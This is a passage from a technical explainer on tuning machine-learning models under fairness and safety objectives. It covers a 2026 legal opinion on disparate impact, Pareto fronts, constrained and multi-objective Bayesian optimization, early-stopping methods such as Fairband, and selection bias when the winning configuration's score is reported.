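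The rule's legal force weakened in 2026. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the guidelines, an employer whose test had unequal results could defend the test by showing that it predicted job performance. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a June 9 opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, concludes that the guidelines are unconstitutional. It argues that they can make an employer liable for unequal results alone, which pushes employers to make decisions by race. Under its reading of the law, unequal results count only as evidence of intentional discrimination.

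The opinion did not repeal the guidelines. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law on job discrimination, asked the White House to review a proposal to withdraw them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reported that the commission was aiming to issue a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027, and that the rule would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines. No final rule had appeared by early December. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has already removed references to the guidelines from its own hiring regulations. But Congress wrote liability for unequal results into the statute in 1991, and the opinion does not bind the courts.

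The opinion also affects tuning, because it treats even a neutral-looking step as intentional discrimination if the purpose is to change the racial balance. An employer that chose a hiring model because it narrowed a racial gap might face that accusation. But the Office of Legal Counsel also accepts that a claimant can succeed by showing that an equally effective alternative with less unequal results was available. For tuned models, that means one with no more error and a narrower gap. B would not qualify as an alternative to A, because its error is six points higher. In US hiring, 80 percent is therefore now a convention of uncertain legal weight, and a company that adopts it as a constraint needs its own reasons.

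### Pareto fronts and the number of objectives

Searching for the whole Pareto front postpones the decision about trade-offs. This suits a project whose stakeholders have not agreed on constraint limits or weights, or don't know what is achievable, but the front gets larger with every added objective.

Suppose the scores of n configurations are independent random numbers without ties. Sort the configurations from best to worst on the first objective. With two objectives, the k-th configuration in this order is on the front only if it has the best second score among the first k, which has probability 1/k. The expected size of the front is therefore 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. With more objectives the same argument applies to the remaining scores. If S(n, m) is the expected size with m objectives, then

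S(n, m) = S(1, m − 1)/1 + S(2, m − 1)/2 + … + S(n, m − 1)/n, with S(n, 1) = 1.

| Objectives | Expected front among 100 random configurations |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 14 |
| 4 | 28 |
| 5 | 44 |

Real scores are rarely independent. If two objectives always agree, the front is a single configuration, and if they are exactly opposed, every configuration is on it. Adding an objective usually enlarges the front and, without ties, never removes a configuration from it. In the loan example, B dominates D, but if the lender also counts response time and D is faster, D joins the front, though it is no better at judging applicants than before.

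A large Pareto front makes it harder both to search for good configurations and to choose among them. *Promoting Fairness* points out that methods that rank configurations by dominance have little basis for ranking them once most are incomparable. Combining the formulations often helps. For example, a lender that must answer within two seconds can make response time a constraint and search for the front on error and the fairness gap alone.

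### The dispute between constraints and fronts

Perrone and colleagues argue that when the limit is known, searching for the whole front wastes trials on unusable configurations. They tested this on census data, using a random forest to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, with a limit of 0.05 on the gap in positive predictions between men and women. They compared their constrained Bayesian optimization with two front-seeking methods, ParEGO and one from the Dragonfly software library, both of which combine the objectives using weights that change from trial to trial. With the same number of trials, the constrained search found better models within the limit. They note in a plot caption that the front-seeking methods found the better front overall.

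Both results are expected, since each method did best at the task it was designed for. The evidence is thin because the comparison covers one type of model on one data set and appears only as a plot of the configurations tried. It supports using a constraint when the limit is settled. A constraint would not help if the limit might later move from 0.05 to 0.15, since a search that concentrated on gaps below 0.05 would give little information about the best models at 0.15.

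Robertson and colleagues accept that constrained search is more efficient when the limits are clear and reasonable, but they consider this unrealistic. The achievable range of a fairness metric depends heavily on the data and the model, especially when several metrics conflict. *Promoting Fairness* adds that a constraint targets a single trade-off, which may not be feasible, without showing the user the alternatives.

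A calculation with the loan example supports them. Take the two groups from the previous section, with repayment rates of 50 and 30 percent, and suppose the lender limits the gaps in approval rate, true positive rate and false positive rate to 0.05 each. The approval gap is then at least

0.2 × (TPR − FPR) − 0.05,

where both rates are those of the group that repays more often, and the 0.05 is the most that the other two tolerances can help. To stay within the limit, TPR − FPR can be at most 0.5. The earlier model had 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so no amount of tuning would produce an equally good model that passes. The lender might not realize this when setting three reasonable-looking limits. Worse, the method of Perrone and colleagues ignores accuracy until it finds an acceptable configuration, so an impossible limit could use up the whole budget and reveal little about which accurate models were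 available. The same three limits can be easy to meet elsewhere. Perrone and colleagues imposed all of them on the census data and still found random forests that lost relatively little accuracy.

Robertson and colleagues also value the front for showing which metrics conflict. They searched for fronts on accuracy (measured by F₁, a score that suits data where one outcome is rare) and on four fairness metrics. Three measured gaps between groups, and the fourth measured how often people with the same true outcome get different predictions. To measure the conflict between two fairness metrics, they optimized for the first and checked how much worse the resulting front was on the second than a front optimized for the second directly. They compared the fronts by hypervolume, the size of the region of scores that a front dominates, scaled from 0 to 1.

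The conflicts varied a lot between data sets. With random forests on the census data, the loss between the individual metric and equal opportunity was 0.337, about a third of the whole scale. On law school admissions, the individual metric conflicted with all three group gaps, but the group gaps did not conflict with one another. On the reoffending data, optimizing for equal approval rates even gave better equal-opportunity results than optimizing for equal opportunity. Robertson and colleagues trace that result to a single model that happened to do well on every fairness metric, so it may be due more to luck in the search than to the metrics. A search with one fixed constraint would not have revealed any of these patterns.

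They also found that searching on all five objectives at once gave fronts about as good as searching on accuracy and one fairness metric at a time. The hypervolumes from the two approaches had a correlation of 0.991. This weakens the objection that methods that search for a Pareto front cope badly with many objectives, although a high correlation alone does not rule out a small, consistent loss.

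Much of the disagreement comes from the number of trials. Robertson and colleagues gave each search 1,000 trials, while Perrone and colleagues typically used 100. Running 1,000 trials is practical for models that train quickly on small tables of data. If a trial takes two hours, 100 trials take about eight days on one machine and 1,000 take nearly three months. With only about 100 trials, a team that has a firm limit on a metric should use it to guide the search. A team without one can first run a small batch of random trials to find out which limits are achievable, then set the constraint.

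After finding the front, someone still has to choose a model from it. In their law school example, Robertson and colleagues imagine a university and its diversity committee agreeing on equal weights for accuracy and approval rates. After seeing the conflict on the front, the two groups change the weights to 0.5 for accuracy, 0.2 for approval rates and 0.3 for the individual metric. They choose the model with the best weighted sum, so a model in a dent, like B, could be on the front and still never be chosen.

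## How the search picks the next configuration

Bayesian optimization picks its next configuration with an acquisition function, a formula that turns the statistical model's predictions into one number per candidate. The search runs a trial on the candidate with the highest number, adds the scores to its data and repeats.

### Predicting untried configurations

The usual model is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar configurations have similar scores. For each untried configuration it gives a predicted score and a standard deviation. Suppose that before any trials the model expects an error of 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and that the first trial gives 0.17. If an untried configuration has a correlation r with the tried one, and measurement noise is negligible, then

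predicted error = 0.25 − 0.08r, with standard deviation 0.05 × √(1 − r²).

The model predicts 0.186 ± 0.03 for a similar configuration (r = 0.8) and 0.242 ± 0.05 for a very different one (r = 0.1), so the trial provides almost no information about the second. With more trials, the calculation uses matrices, but the principle is the same.

Perrone and colleagues use one Gaussian process for the error and another for the fairness gap. Their search follows these steps:

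1. Train and score five random configurations.
2. Fit both Gaussian processes to the results.
3. Find the candidate with the best combination of likely improvement in error and likely compliance with the fairness limit.
4. Run that trial, add its scores to the data and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.
5. Return the most accurate configuration that met the limit.

### Expected improvement with a limit

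Suppose the limit on the gap is 0.05 and the best acceptable trial so far has an error of 0.20. Expected improvement is the average amount by which a new trial would reduce that error, counting any worse result as zero. If the model predicts an error of μ with a standard deviation of σ, the formula is

EI = σ × (z × Φ(z) + φ(z)), where z = (0.20 − μ)/σ.

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ is the area under it to the left of z. If the model predicts a gap of m with a standard deviation of s, the chance of meeting the limit is Φ((0.05 − m)/s). Constrained expected improvement multiplies the expected improvement by this chance, because a trial that breaks the limit counts as no improvement, however accurate it is.

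| | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted error | 0.18 ± 0.02 | 0.20 ± 0.02 |
| Predicted gap | 0.06 ± 0.01 | 0.03 ± 0.01 |
| Expected improvement | 0.0217 | 0.0080 |
| Chance of meeting the limit | 16% | 98% |
| Product | 0.0034 | 0.0078 |

Candidate 1 probably has the lower error, but it probably also breaks the limit, so the search tries candidate 2 next. Candidate 2's predicted error only equals the current best, but its expected improvement is still above zero because its true error could be lower.

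The formula also gives higher scores to uncertain predictions. A third candidate with an error of 0.21 ± 0.05 and a gap of 0.04 ± 0.02 has a worse predicted error and gap than candidate 2. Its product is 0.0106, so the search would try it before either of the others. The wide error range makes a large improvement possible, and a bad result uses up only one trial.

According to *Predictive Entropy Search for Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints* (2015), Schonlau and colleagues proposed this method in 1998, and several groups independently developed it again in 2013 and 2014. The expected improvement formula in Perrone and colleagues' paper mistakenly uses the variance instead of the standard deviation and reverses the sign of z, so a search that followed it literally would prefer candidates with higher predicted errors. Perrone and colleagues ran their experiments with an existing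 software library, so these mistakes may affect only the printed text.

### Noisy and related constraints

Measured fairness gaps are noisy, so a trial can meet the limit by luck. Suppose an unacceptable model has an error of 0.15 and, by chance, a measured gap of 0.045. If the search treats that measurement as exact, 0.15 becomes the error to beat, and candidate 2's expected improvement falls from 0.0080 to 0.00004. The search can then pass over configurations that really are acceptable.

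Gelbart, Snoek and Adams (2014), in *Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints*, accept a configuration only if the model is, for example, 95 percent confident that it meets the limit. With a standard error of 0.02, a measured gap of 0.045 gives only about 60 percent confidence if the measurement is the only evidence. Reaching 95 percent would take a measured gap of about 0.017. The rule therefore excludes some acceptable configurations.

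A Gaussian process can also predict a negative gap, which is impossible for an absolute difference. Gelbart and colleagues handle similar problems by transforming the measurement, such as by modeling the logarithm of a running time. For a fairness gap, the analyst could model the signed difference between the groups and calculate the chance that it lies between −0.05 and 0.05.

With several limits, the standard method multiplies the chances of meeting each one, which assumes that the outcomes are independent. Three limits with an 80 percent chance each would give a combined chance of 51 percent. But gaps in approval rate, true positive rate and false positive rate are mathematically related, and if they rise and fall together, the real chance could be close to 80 percent. Perrone and colleagues avoid the assumption by combining all the limits into a single yes-or-no result, but this loses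 information about how close a trial came to passing.

### Before any trial is acceptable

Expected improvement needs an acceptable trial to improve on, and the first few trials may not include one. If a tenth of all configurations meet the limit, five random trials have a 41 percent chance of finding at least one. *A Constrained Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization Method* (2025), which combines constraints with approximate trials that take less compute, has the same requirement.

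Until it finds an acceptable trial, Perrone and colleagues' search ignores accuracy and tries whichever candidate is most likely to meet the limit. Suppose one candidate has a predicted gap of 0.01 ± 0.01 and a predicted error of 0.40, and another has a gap of 0.04 ± 0.01 and an error of 0.15. The first has a nearly 100 percent chance of meeting the limit and the second has an 84 percent chance, so the search tries the first despite its much higher predicted error. This phase can also select the useless models described earlier, such as one that approves everyone. *A General Framework for Constrained Bayesian Optimization using Information-based Search* (2015) criticizes this kind of phase as inefficient because it ignores the data already collected on the objective.

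Limiting error as well as the gap would rule out the useless models, but it would also make the first acceptable trial harder to find. Standard methods predict separately for each candidate whether it meets the limits. *Bayesian Optimisation under State-Preservation Constraints* (2026) instead approximates the whole set of acceptable configurations as a geometric object.

### Safe Bayesian optimization

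Constrained search finds where the limit lies partly by trying configurations that break it. The third candidate above has a 31 percent chance of breaking the limit, but the search tries it first. This does no harm if a trial only scores a model on stored data, but it matters if the model is deciding real loan applications or answering real users.

"Safe" Bayesian optimization is for those cases. It starts from a configuration known to be acceptable and runs a new trial only if the model predicts with high confidence that the limit will hold. One possible rule requires the predicted gap plus two standard deviations not to exceed the limit. Candidate 2 just passes, at 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.05, but the other two reach 0.08, so the search may not try them. It may not start with random trials either. These restrictions slow the search, and it may never reach a good region if unacceptable configurations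 lie in between. If the model underestimates its uncertainty, the search may still run trials that break the limit.

If the dangerous configurations are known in advance, it is simpler to exclude them. Gelbart and colleagues give the example of chemists who know that some mixtures explode and don't want to find the boundary by trial and error. In all these methods, "safe" describes the trials, so an ordinary constrained search with a limit on attack success rate is not safe optimization, even though it may produce a safer chatbot.

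### Searching for a whole front

The simplest way to search for a Pareto front is to change the weights at every step. ParEGO, which Knowles published in 2006, draws random weights, combines each past trial's scores into one number, fits a Gaussian process to those numbers and applies expected improvement. For scores c₁ and c₂ with weights w₁ and w₂, the combined score is

max(w₁c₁, w₂c₂) + ρ × (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂),

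where ρ is a small constant. The second term helps to separate trials whose larger weighted scores are equal. As the previous section showed, the first term can select loan model B, which lies in a dent in the front. B wins when the weight on error is between about 0.35 and 0.56, while C wins below that range and A above it.

Some methods still use plain weighted sums with random weights. *Multi-objective Hyperparameter Optimization with Expert Priors* (Basu, Alipour and colleagues, 2025) found that these worked better in its method than an alternative that can, in theory, reach every part of a non-convex front. But *Multi-objective Asynchronous Successive Halving* (Schmucker, Donini and colleagues, 2021) attributes the poor results of weighted sums on census data to a non-convex front. The mostly convex fronts in *Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization* don't contradict this,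 because they came from different data sets and a different fairness metric. A small batch of random trials may give some idea of the front's shape before the search starts.

Another approach rates each candidate by how much it would add to the front's hypervolume. For two scores, the hypervolume is the area between the front and a reference point that marks the worst scores worth counting. With a reference point of (0.3, 0.3), the area for A, B and C divides into three rectangles.

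| Range of errors | Best gap available | Area |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 to 0.16 | 0.20 (A) | 0.06 × 0.10 = 0.0060 |
| 0.16 to 0.20 | 0.11 (B) | 0.04 × 0.19 = 0.0076 |
| 0.20 to 0.30 | 0.04 (C) | 0.10 × 0.26 = 0.0260 |
| Total | | 0.0396 |

A new configuration at (0.13, 0.14) would add a rectangle of area 0.03 × 0.06 = 0.0018. One at (0.15, 0.10) would add 0.0014, even though it dominates B and the first one dominates nothing. Since the scores of an untried configuration are uncertain, the search averages the gain over the distribution of scores predicted by the Gaussian processes. This average is the expected hypervolume improvement, which *Bayesian Optimisation under State-Preservation Constraints* credits to a 2006 paper by Emmerich and colleagues.

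Rescaling a score along with its reference value does not change the ranking of candidates, because it multiplies every gain by the same factor. Moving the reference point can change the ranking a lot. A configuration at (0.08, 0.28), slightly more accurate than A and much less fair, would add 0.0004 to the area. With the reference point at (1, 1), it would add 0.0144, eight times as much as the balanced configuration at (0.13, 0.14). The search would then spend more of its trials on extreme configurations.

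Tree-structured Parzen estimators (TPE) model the hyperparameters of good trials instead of predicting scores. Suppose a search has run 50 trials and counts the best 10 as good. If 6 of those 10 used shallow trees and 8 of the other 40 did, shallow trees are three times as common among the good trials, so the search will favor them. *Promoting Fairness* notes that TPE handles hyperparameters that exist only for some models, such as tree depth, well, while standard Gaussian processes cannot handle choices between categories. The paper's fair version of TPE ranks trials by a weighted sum of performance and fairness. A search for a whole front could instead use dominance to decide which trials count as good.

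Evolutionary methods keep a population of configurations and make new ones by changing or combining the best. NSGA-II, the best-known of these methods, first sorts the population into layers. The top layer is the Pareto front, which for the five loan models is A, B and C. Without those three, nothing dominates D or E, so they form the next layer. Within a layer, NSGA-II ranks the two end configurations first, then favors those whose neighbors are far away. If it could keep only two models, it would keep A and C. Mukherjee and Tanjim's search, described earlier, replaces random changes with rewrites by an AI system.

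These methods differ in how much computation they need to choose a configuration. Schmucker, Donini and colleagues found in *Multi-Objective Multi-Fidelity Hyperparameter Optimization with Application to Fairness* (2020) that plain random weights took about a hundredth as much time per step as expected hypervolume improvement. They also note that the computation needed for a hypervolume grows exponentially with the number of objectives. But Basu and colleagues' method took 10 seconds to choose each configuration for a language model that took 2.3 hours to train. The extra computation matters mostly for small models that train in seconds, and random search was surprisingly competitive on those in the 2020 experiments.

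### Stopping weak trials early

Another way to save computation is to abandon poor trials before they finish. In successive halving, the search trains many configurations briefly, keeps the best fraction, trains those for longer, and repeats until one is left. Starting with many configurations means judging each on very little training, but a search that starts with few can miss good ones. Hyperband, which Li and colleagues proposed in 2016, avoids this choice by running several groups that start with different numbers of configurations.

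Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues (2020) adapted Hyperband to fairness in *A Bandit-Based Algorithm for Fairness-Aware Hyperparameter Optimization* and named the result Fairband. Each round keeps about a third of the configurations and triples each one's share of the training data. The table shows how many configurations in each group train on each share.

| | 1.2% of data | 3.7% | 11% | 33% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
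| Group 1 | 81 | 27 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Group 2 | | 34 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Group 3 | | | 15 | 5 | 1 |
| Group 4 | | | | 8 | 2 |
| Group 5 | | | | | 5 |

After each round, Fairband measures every remaining model's performance and fairness on the validation set, ranks the models by a weighted sum of the two and keeps only the highest-ranked ones. The user can fix the weight or let Fairband recalculate it each round with the automatic formula from the previous section. The whole search tries 143 configurations with about as much compute as 23 full trainings, which is about six times as many as random search could try with the same compute.

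With automatic weighting, whether a model is eliminated depends partly on the round it is in. Suppose model P scores 0.30 for performance and 0.70 for fairness, and model Q scores 0.20 and 0.95. In an early round where performance has a weight of 0.8, P beats Q by 0.38 to 0.35. With a weight of 0.5, Q would win by 0.575 to 0.50. But if Q was eliminated in the early round, it cannot return within that group.

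In their 2020 method, Schmucker and colleagues score each configuration under 100 random sets of weights and keep its lowest score. This is meant to retain any configuration that does well under some weighting, but it can rank a useless model first. With two metrics, the smallest of 100 random weights on error will be about 0.01. With that weight, a model that approves everyone, with an error of 0.50 and a gap of zero, scores about 0.005. That beats the best scores of C (about 0.04), A (about 0.10) and B (about 0.11).

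Their 2021 method replaces the weights with dominance. It sorts the trials into layers, as NSGA-II does, and chooses within each layer either by NSGA-II's rule or by repeatedly taking the trial farthest from those already chosen. It is also asynchronous, so a free machine starts the next promising trial without waiting for the rest of the round. In one test, the methods searched 15,625 neural networks whose error and prediction time were already recorded. The searches that used weights concentrated on fast networks and missed the slower, more accurate ones. The two searches that used dominance explored more evenly and came closer to the true front.

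Dominance does not remove useless models, though. Nothing dominates the model that approves everyone, because no other model has a smaller gap, and NSGA-II is also more likely to keep it because it lies at one end of the front. The simplest remedy is to drop any model whose error is above a fixed limit before sorting. In a hypervolume search, a reference point of 0.3 on error has the same effect, since a model with an error of 0.50 adds no area.

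### Whether early scores predict final ones

Early stopping works only if the configurations that look best after brief training are still among the best at the end. This is a safe assumption for scores such as a network's size, which is known before training begins, and its prediction time, which depends mainly on its design and so doesn't change with more training. Much of the evidence for early stopping with several objectives comes from searches that combined error with time, cost or size, so it is of little use for judging whether early stopping works for fairness or refusal.

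Cruz and colleagues offer some evidence on fairness. On census data and bank account applications, the share of models on the Pareto front rose steadily from round to round. They take this as confirmation that the search strategy works. But models in later rounds have seen more data, so their share on the front would probably rise even if the search eliminated models at random. A stronger test would train the eliminated models fully and check how many should have survived.

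The first group begins with 81 configurations trained on 1.2 percent of the bank data, a share with only about 60 cases of fraud. As training continued on larger shares, the models caught more fraud but became much less fair. If every model's fairness fell by the same amount, the ranking would still be right, but a fixed limit on fairness would be too easy to meet in the early rounds.

We can expect this with approval rates because a model can look fair when it can hardly tell good borrowers from bad ones. The earlier loan model with equal error rates, a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2, had an approval gap of 0.12. A barely trained version with a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.4 would have a gap of 0.04 and would meet a limit of 0.05.

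Early fairness scores are also noisy. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained small neural networks on census data for 300 epochs, or passes through the training data. Accuracy settled before epoch 100, but the fairness gap kept changing, often widely from one epoch to the next. The main cause was the random order of the training examples. The fairness gaps of runs that shared the same order but started from different weights had a correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.04 for runs that shared starting weights but used different orders. Predictions changed most often for the smallest group, women with high incomes.

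Ganesh and colleagues did not test early stopping, but their results suggest that a ranking based on a single checkpoint could be largely luck. The spread of fairness gaps across epochs 100 to 300 of one run closely matched the spread across 200 separate runs, so an analyst can estimate the noise without retraining. Averaging the gap over several late checkpoints should also give a steadier score than using only the last one. Choosing the fairest checkpoint would make the score less reliable, because it favors checkpoints whose gap is small by chance.

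Tuning on a small language model and then applying the settings to a larger one relies on a similar assumption. A small model may have a low attack success rate because it cannot write a useful answer to a harmful request. A larger model with the same settings might be able to, so the small model's score could be misleading. One check is to run a few configurations on both models and compare the rankings, including separate rankings for attack success and over-refusal.

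Basu and colleagues' method, PriMO, relies less on early scores. It uses short trials only to find promising starting points, then switches to Bayesian optimization that uses only results from fully trained models. The user can also supply a guess about where the best configuration lies for each objective. The search multiplies its acquisition function by this guess, raised to an exponent that shrinks quickly. With four hyperparameters, the exponent is 0.78 after one trial of the second phase and 0.02 after four. A quarter of the time, the search leaves the guess out.

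On eight benchmarks, with enough compute for 20 full training runs, PriMO ranked best overall against methods that included ParEGO, NSGA-II and Schmucker and colleagues' 2021 method. When the user's guesses about good configurations were wrong for both objectives, PriMO started badly but nearly caught up with the best of the other methods. The objectives were error and training cost, so the benchmarks do not show whether short trials predict fairness or safety well. A misleading early score would do less harm in PriMO, where it would only give the search a poor start, than in Fairband, where it can permanently eliminate a good configuration from its group.

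## Choosing one configuration and testing it on new data

A search produces a list of trials with their scores. Someone then has to choose one configuration to deploy and test it on data that the search did not use.

### Picking a point from the front

The choice is easiest when limits set outside the search rule out most of the candidates. A lender that must keep the fairness gap at or below 0.12 can drop loan model A, and if it also needs an error of at most 0.18, only B remains.

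When several configurations remain, the analyst can compare the trade-off at each step along the front. Suppose the search also found model G, with an error of 0.15 and a gap of 0.10, which dominates B. Moving from A to G adds half a point of error for each point of gap closed, and moving from G to C adds 0.83. G is the knee of this front, the point beyond which closing each further point of gap adds more error.

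*Balancing the exploration-exploitation trade-off in active learning for surrogate model-based reliability analysis* (2025) describes a common way to find the knee. The analyst rescales both scores to run from 0 to 1 along the front, draws a straight line between the front's two ends and picks the configuration farthest from that line. G's rescaled scores, 0.5 and 0.375, add up to 0.875. The two scores of any point on the line add up to 1, so G is on the better side of it.

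This rule can mislead on small fronts. If the search had found only A, B and C, B's rescaled scores would add up to 1.04, putting it on the worse side of the line, but a program that measured the distance without checking the side would still report B as the knee. The knee also depends on the ends of the front. If the search had kept the useless model that approves everyone, with an error of 0.50 and no gap, the line would run from A to that model, and the knee would move from G to C.

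*Post-hoc Selection of Pareto-Optimal Solutions in Search and Recommendation* (2023) collects other formulas. One picks the configuration closest to an ideal point that combines the best score on each objective, and others use a weighted mean or the hypervolume. The paper presents consistency and impartiality as advantages of such formulas. But they use only the shape of the front, which contains no information about how a wrongly refused loan affects an applicant. A knee is a reasonable starting point for people with no firm preference, but it is a poor substitute for deciding how much each objective matters.

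Karl and colleagues also describe showing people pairs of configurations, asking which they prefer and inferring their priorities from the answers. The answers can also reveal the kind of rule people use. Suppose a lender prefers B to both A and C. No weighted sum fits both answers, because B lies in a dent in the Pareto front. The lender probably has a limit in mind, and it would help to ask what it is.

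Other people can judge the choice only if the team keeps a record of it. The record should include:

- every configuration tried, including abandoned ones, with all its scores and the number of cases behind each score
- the limits or weights, who set them, and whether they did so before or after seeing the front
- the runners-up, and why the team passed them over
- which data the team used to choose the configuration, and which data produced the final score
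- the scores of the default configuration on the same data

With the full list, a critic who cares more about fairness than the developer did can pick a different configuration and see how much worse it scores on the other metrics.

### Why the winning score is too good

Suppose a team tries 48 configurations of a chatbot's instructions and filters, all with a true failure rate of 40 percent. The team scores each one on 50 prompts, which gives a standard error of 6.9 percentage points. By chance, the best of the 48 scores will be about 2.2 standard errors better than average, so that configuration will appear to fail only about 25 percent of the time. The team will think tuning removed more than a third of the failures, even though it removed none.

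The table shows roughly how much better than its true rate the winner looks, for different numbers of prompts and configurations.

| Prompts per configuration | 5 configurations | 48 configurations | 500 configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| 500 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 5,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

These figures assume that the scores are independent. If every configuration answers the same prompts, an easy set of prompts raises all their scores, so the scores differ less by chance. With a correlation of 0.5 between the scores, the bias of 0.15 would fall to about 0.11.

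Real configurations also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, model this case. If the true rates have a standard deviation of s and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of e, the winner's score is too good by an average of

κ × e² / √(s² + e²),

where κ is the number of standard deviations by which the best of K random draws beats the mean (about 2.2 for 48 draws). If the 48 true rates averaged 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the winner would have a measured rate of about 0.21 and a true rate of about 0.33. Tuning would have helped, but by only about a third as much as it seemed.

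Hu and Tang measured the effect in systems where a language model repeatedly rewrites its own instructions and keeps a new version if it scores better on a small set of questions. The final score on those questions was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on 600 other questions when 16 questions were used for selection, and 1 to 5 points higher when 256 were used. Stricter rules for accepting a new version did not beat keeping whatever scored better.

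The same bias affects public rankings of language models. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the top scores on 14 benchmarks were between 0.09 and 3.86 points too high. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on 500 software engineering tasks, the estimate was 0.9 points, slightly more than the median improvement of 0.8 points each time a new entry took the lead in 2025.

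Their method would also work on a tuning log. It draws many random samples of the tasks, each smaller than the full set, and ranks the models on each sample. It estimates the bias by averaging how much each winner's sample score exceeds its full-set score, then scaling the result down to allow for the smaller samples. It also counts how often each model comes first. On SWE-bench Verified, 13 of the 173 models were too close to the top to separate. A team with 13 configurations this close could reasonably choose the cheapest or the simplest.

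### Fresh data for the final score

A score on data that played no part in the search does not have this bias, even if the data set is small. By Xu and colleagues' rule for sizing benchmarks, reducing the bias to one percentage point by enlarging the search data would take about 12,000 prompts for each of the 48 configurations. Testing only the winner on a few hundred new prompts would remove the bias and leave only ordinary sampling error.

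Hu and Tang found that scoring the starting and final instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the reported gain, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

*Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out that calling a data set a test set does not keep it fresh. If a team tests its chosen configuration, dislikes the result, picks another from the list and reports the new one's score on the same data, it has used the test set for selection, and the reported score is biased again.

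Selection bias can also lead to the wrong conclusion about whether tuning helped. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, tuned the prompts of 11 language models on mathematics and law questions. Reporting the score used to select the winning prompt overestimated performance by 1 to 3 points on average, and was correct about whether the tuned system beat the default in 109 of 176 comparisons. Their alternative splits a separate pool of questions many times, weights the shortlisted prompts by their scores on one part and scores the weighted mix on the other. It was correct in 167 of the comparisons. These results favor the alternative somewhat, because the reference answers for the comparisons came from the same weighting rule.

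### When tuning picks a worse configuration

An inflated score does little harm if the selected configuration is still the best one. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) examines how often it isn't.

| Leader | Validation error | Error on new data |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Second | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Third | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The third leader's validation score is 0.03 too optimistic. Schneider and colleagues use "overtuning" only for a different quantity, the 0.01 by which the final choice is worse on new data than an earlier leader. Tuning could have reduced the error by 0.02, so the search lost half of the possible gain.

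A reanalysis of published runs from seven tuning studies excluded those in which tuning barely improved on the starting configuration. About 60 percent of the remaining runs had no overtuning. In about 10 percent, the final choice was worse on new data than the starting configuration. Overtuning was most common with small data sets and flexible models.

Repeated cross-validation reduced overtuning. In five-fold cross-validation, the analyst divides the data into five parts, uses each in turn as the validation set and averages the results. The repeated version does this several times with new divisions. According to earlier research that Schneider and colleagues cite, setting aside a separate data set for the final choice can make the result worse because it leaves less data for the search. Schneider and colleagues' own runs used accuracy and similar measures. A fairness gap measured on a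 small group is noisier, so overtuning on it is probably more common.

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, offer the most reassuring evidence. They trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks and compared choosing the best of 30 configurations on a validation set with choosing it on the test set, which is a forbidden practice. Choosing on the test set inflated scores on every benchmark, but in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark that they report in most detail, the inflation was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. In nearly half the runs on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, both approaches led to the same configuration. Rankings of models barely changed. Fregonara and colleagues urge researchers to report tuning on the test set openly.

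These results are consistent with the earlier ones, because a ranking stays the same when every model's results are overly favorable by about the same amount. But a lender with a limit on the fairness gap needs to know the gap itself, and a chatbot developer with a limit on attack success rate needs to know that rate. The benchmarks in Fregonara and colleagues' study also used between 2,767 and 60,000 examples, and the bias is much larger with 50 prompts.

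### Whole fronts on new data

With several objectives, noise can change which configurations are on the Pareto front.

| Model | Validation data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10, 0.20 | 0.12, 0.18 |
| B | 0.16, 0.11 | 0.19, 0.12 |
| C | 0.20, 0.04 | 0.18, 0.07 |

On the new data, C dominates B. But reporting the front as only A and C would hide a result that the lender might have got, because the lender had to choose using the validation data, where B looked like a sensible compromise.

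Feurer and colleagues therefore compute two fronts from the configurations that the search returned. The optimistic front contains the configurations that no other returned configuration dominates on the test data, here A and C. The pessimistic front contains those that dominate no other, here A and B, and shows how an unlucky choice would turn out. With the earlier reference point (0.3, 0.3), the optimistic front has a hypervolume of 0.0348 and the pessimistic front 0.0282. The difference, 0.0066, is the approximation gap. If it is zero, every returned configuration is still on the front.

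They used random search to tune a random forest on the German credit data, a set of 1,000 loan applicants. The objectives were precision and recall (also called the true positive rate).

| Trials | Validation hypervolume | Pessimistic | Optimistic | Approximation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.566 | 0.565 | 0.583 | 0.018 |
| 100 | 0.636 | 0.597 | 0.613 | 0.016 |
| 200 | 0.643 | 0.606 | 0.627 | 0.021 |
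| 500 | 0.656 | 0.572 | 0.638 | 0.066 |

The gap was more than three times as large at 500 trials as at 50, though it did not grow steadily. Between 200 and 500 trials, the front kept improving on validation data while the pessimistic front got worse. A user who chose a poor configuration after 500 trials would have gained almost nothing from the last 450.

The two fronts also allow more cautious comparisons between models. Feurer and colleagues call one model better only if its pessimistic hypervolume exceeds the other's optimistic one. By that standard, in their figures, a linear model is better than the random forest after 50 trials, the random forest is better after 100 and 200, and neither is clearly better after 500. The test set had only about 200 applicants, so some of the movement between fronts is noise in the test scores.

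### Learn-then-test

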